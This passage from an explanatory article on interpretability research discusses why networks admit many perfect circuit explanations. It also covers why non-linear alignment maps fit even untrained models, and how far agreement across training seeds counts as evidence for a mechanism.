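The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The circuit-first search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. For the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different places.

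Some of this variety may reflect redundancy. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two neurons and outputs 1 if their sum is above 0.5. Either neuron still gives the right answer if the other is deleted, so there are two perfect circuits with one hidden neuron each. These two explanations are compatible, because both follow from the fuller explanation that the network holds two copies of its input and needs only one.

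Other interpretations differ less than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Half of these treat the first neuron as a "not both" gate and half as a "neither" gate. The boundaries in the list show why:

| Network's inputs | Neuron's activation | Boundary at −0.003 | Boundary at 0.321 |
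| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | in between | 1 | 0 |
| Neither is 1 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting gate | | not both | neither |

The neuron has three levels of activation, which correspond to the number of inputs that are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so the interpreter has to merge two of the levels. Both ways of merging them are consistent.

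Many of the 24 interpretations also differ only in situations that never arise. In two of them, the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither". In one of these, a later neuron is 1 if at least one of the two neurons is 1, and in the other, it copies the first. These gates differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1. No input produces that combination, because if neither input is 1 then they are not both 1. If we group the 24 interpretations by the values they give each neuron on the actual inputs, we get only six groups. An experimenter could often decide between interpretations within a group by forcing the neurons into a combination that no input produces and measuring the later neuron's response.

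So the raw counts exaggerate the disagreement, at least in this circuit. But they are also too low in one respect, because the circuit-first search did not consider gates spread over several neurons and, in the larger experiments, left out the densest circuits.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

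Enumerating the circuits of a large network is impossible, so Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers. They found 3,209 circuits there that worked when given the network's own intermediate values. Adding all of the earlier layers to any one of these gives a circuit for the whole network. Larger networks can therefore have many perfect circuits, but the layers searched were only three neurons wide, so the result does not show how quickly the number grows in a language model.

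### Alignment maps that fit untrained networks

A variable in an algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers often search for an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates that puts the variable into a few coordinates of its own. They swap those coordinates between two inputs, convert back to ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. Most work uses linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition also allows nonlinear ones.

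Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
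- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions explain why the result holds. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently flexible map can compute what the algorithm would output after the exchange, then set the activations so that the network gives the same output. The alignment is perfect, but only because the map itself computes the algorithm's output.

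Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used text like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". They tried to align Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with an algorithm for this task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name.

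With non-linear maps, the accuracy was 100% even for randomly initialised models. These models cannot do the task, so they do not satisfy the theorem's last condition and the proof does not cover them. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map the accuracy was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the earlier ones. High accuracy on this measure therefore cannot show that the model has learned the algorithm.

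The maps had low accuracy on a harder test, in which the sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. An ordinary test set with familiar names would not have revealed this failure.

The theorem does not apply when the map is restricted to linear functions, and the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely. But this restriction assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which is part of what we want to find out. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may learn some of the task.

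### One correct explanation or several useful ones

Some researchers hope to find the one correct decomposition of a network. This hope is reasonable in at least some cases, because parameter decomposition can recover the mechanisms of small models when those mechanisms are already known. Méloux and colleagues point out that papers often refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one.

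A network's fixed parameters determine what it computes on each input, but not which higher-level description of that computation is best. In the XOR example, people can agree on the first neuron's activation and still disagree about whether to call it "not both" or "neither". Counting how many inputs are 1 describes the neuron better than either gate, so a richer vocabulary can sometimes settle such a dispute. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less. Méloux and colleagues found that this preference did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

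Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct decomposition exists. Training may succeed because a network has many good solutions, and there may likewise be many good decompositions. They consider consistency across seeds desirable but less important than faithfulness to the network's computation.

One can also require only that an explanation predict and control behaviour, in which case two explanations that make the same predictions are equally good. This is sensible when the purpose is clear, but it makes the choice of test crucial. For example, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps were perfect on familiar names but poor on new ones. The two versions of the later XOR neuron agree on every ordinary input but differ on a combination that somebody could produce by editing the network. An explanation that has predicted ordinary behaviour well may therefore predict the effects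 of an edit poorly.

### Agreement across seeds as evidence

Trott argues that interpretability research usually aims at general claims, so it needs to establish which findings carry over to other models. Agreement across training runs is direct evidence for such a claim. If training runs from nine seeds all produce a head that attends to the previous token, this architecture and these data tend to produce such heads. The bias these runs share is part of what the claim describes.

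When several networks agree, their agreement shows only that the result holds across the factors that varied between them. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT all failed on passives, for instance, but they shared their pretrained weights, so copies with different pretrained weights might not fail in the same way.

Agreement between several runs of an interpretability tool on one network is weaker evidence that a feature is real, because the tool's bias can make it repeat the same mistake. Suppose a feature the network really uses recurs in 90% of reruns. If a feature the tool invents would recur in only 10%, one recurrence turns even odds that the feature is real into 9 to 1. If an invented feature would also recur in 90%, the odds stay even however many reruns agree. A tool with no randomness gives the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

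Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret. If a feature disappears when only the method's random seed changes, the network and the method together do not determine that feature, though it may still be useful.

Researchers can use untrained networks to check for shared bias. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders gave plausible features for networks with random weights, so plausible features alone are not evidence of learned computation. A direct test would train several autoencoders on the same random network and compare their features. If they agreed as much as autoencoders trained on the finished network, the agreement would probably come from the texts or the autoencoders. Bushnaq and colleagues' baseline of 0.01 compares decompositions before their own training, so it rules out chance but not a bias that the method introduces.

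Biderman and colleagues want researchers to study training directly and ask why a mechanism developed. They describe neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class, which once looked like a promising basis for explanations. Later work found that these neurons harmed performance, and another study traced them to an early stage of training. Anyone studying only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for something important to how it classifies images.

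Researchers can also test a mechanism by changing the training run, without relying on agreement between runs. Biderman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax and later improved at grammar. The experimenters changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

Such experiments require control over training, and most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints or models from other seeds. Someone with only the final parameters can still test an explanation by using it to predict the effect of an intervention, preferably one unlike those used to find the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends checking whether removing a feature removes the behaviour attributed to it, whether activating the feature alone produces that behaviour, and whether the feature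 affects anything else.
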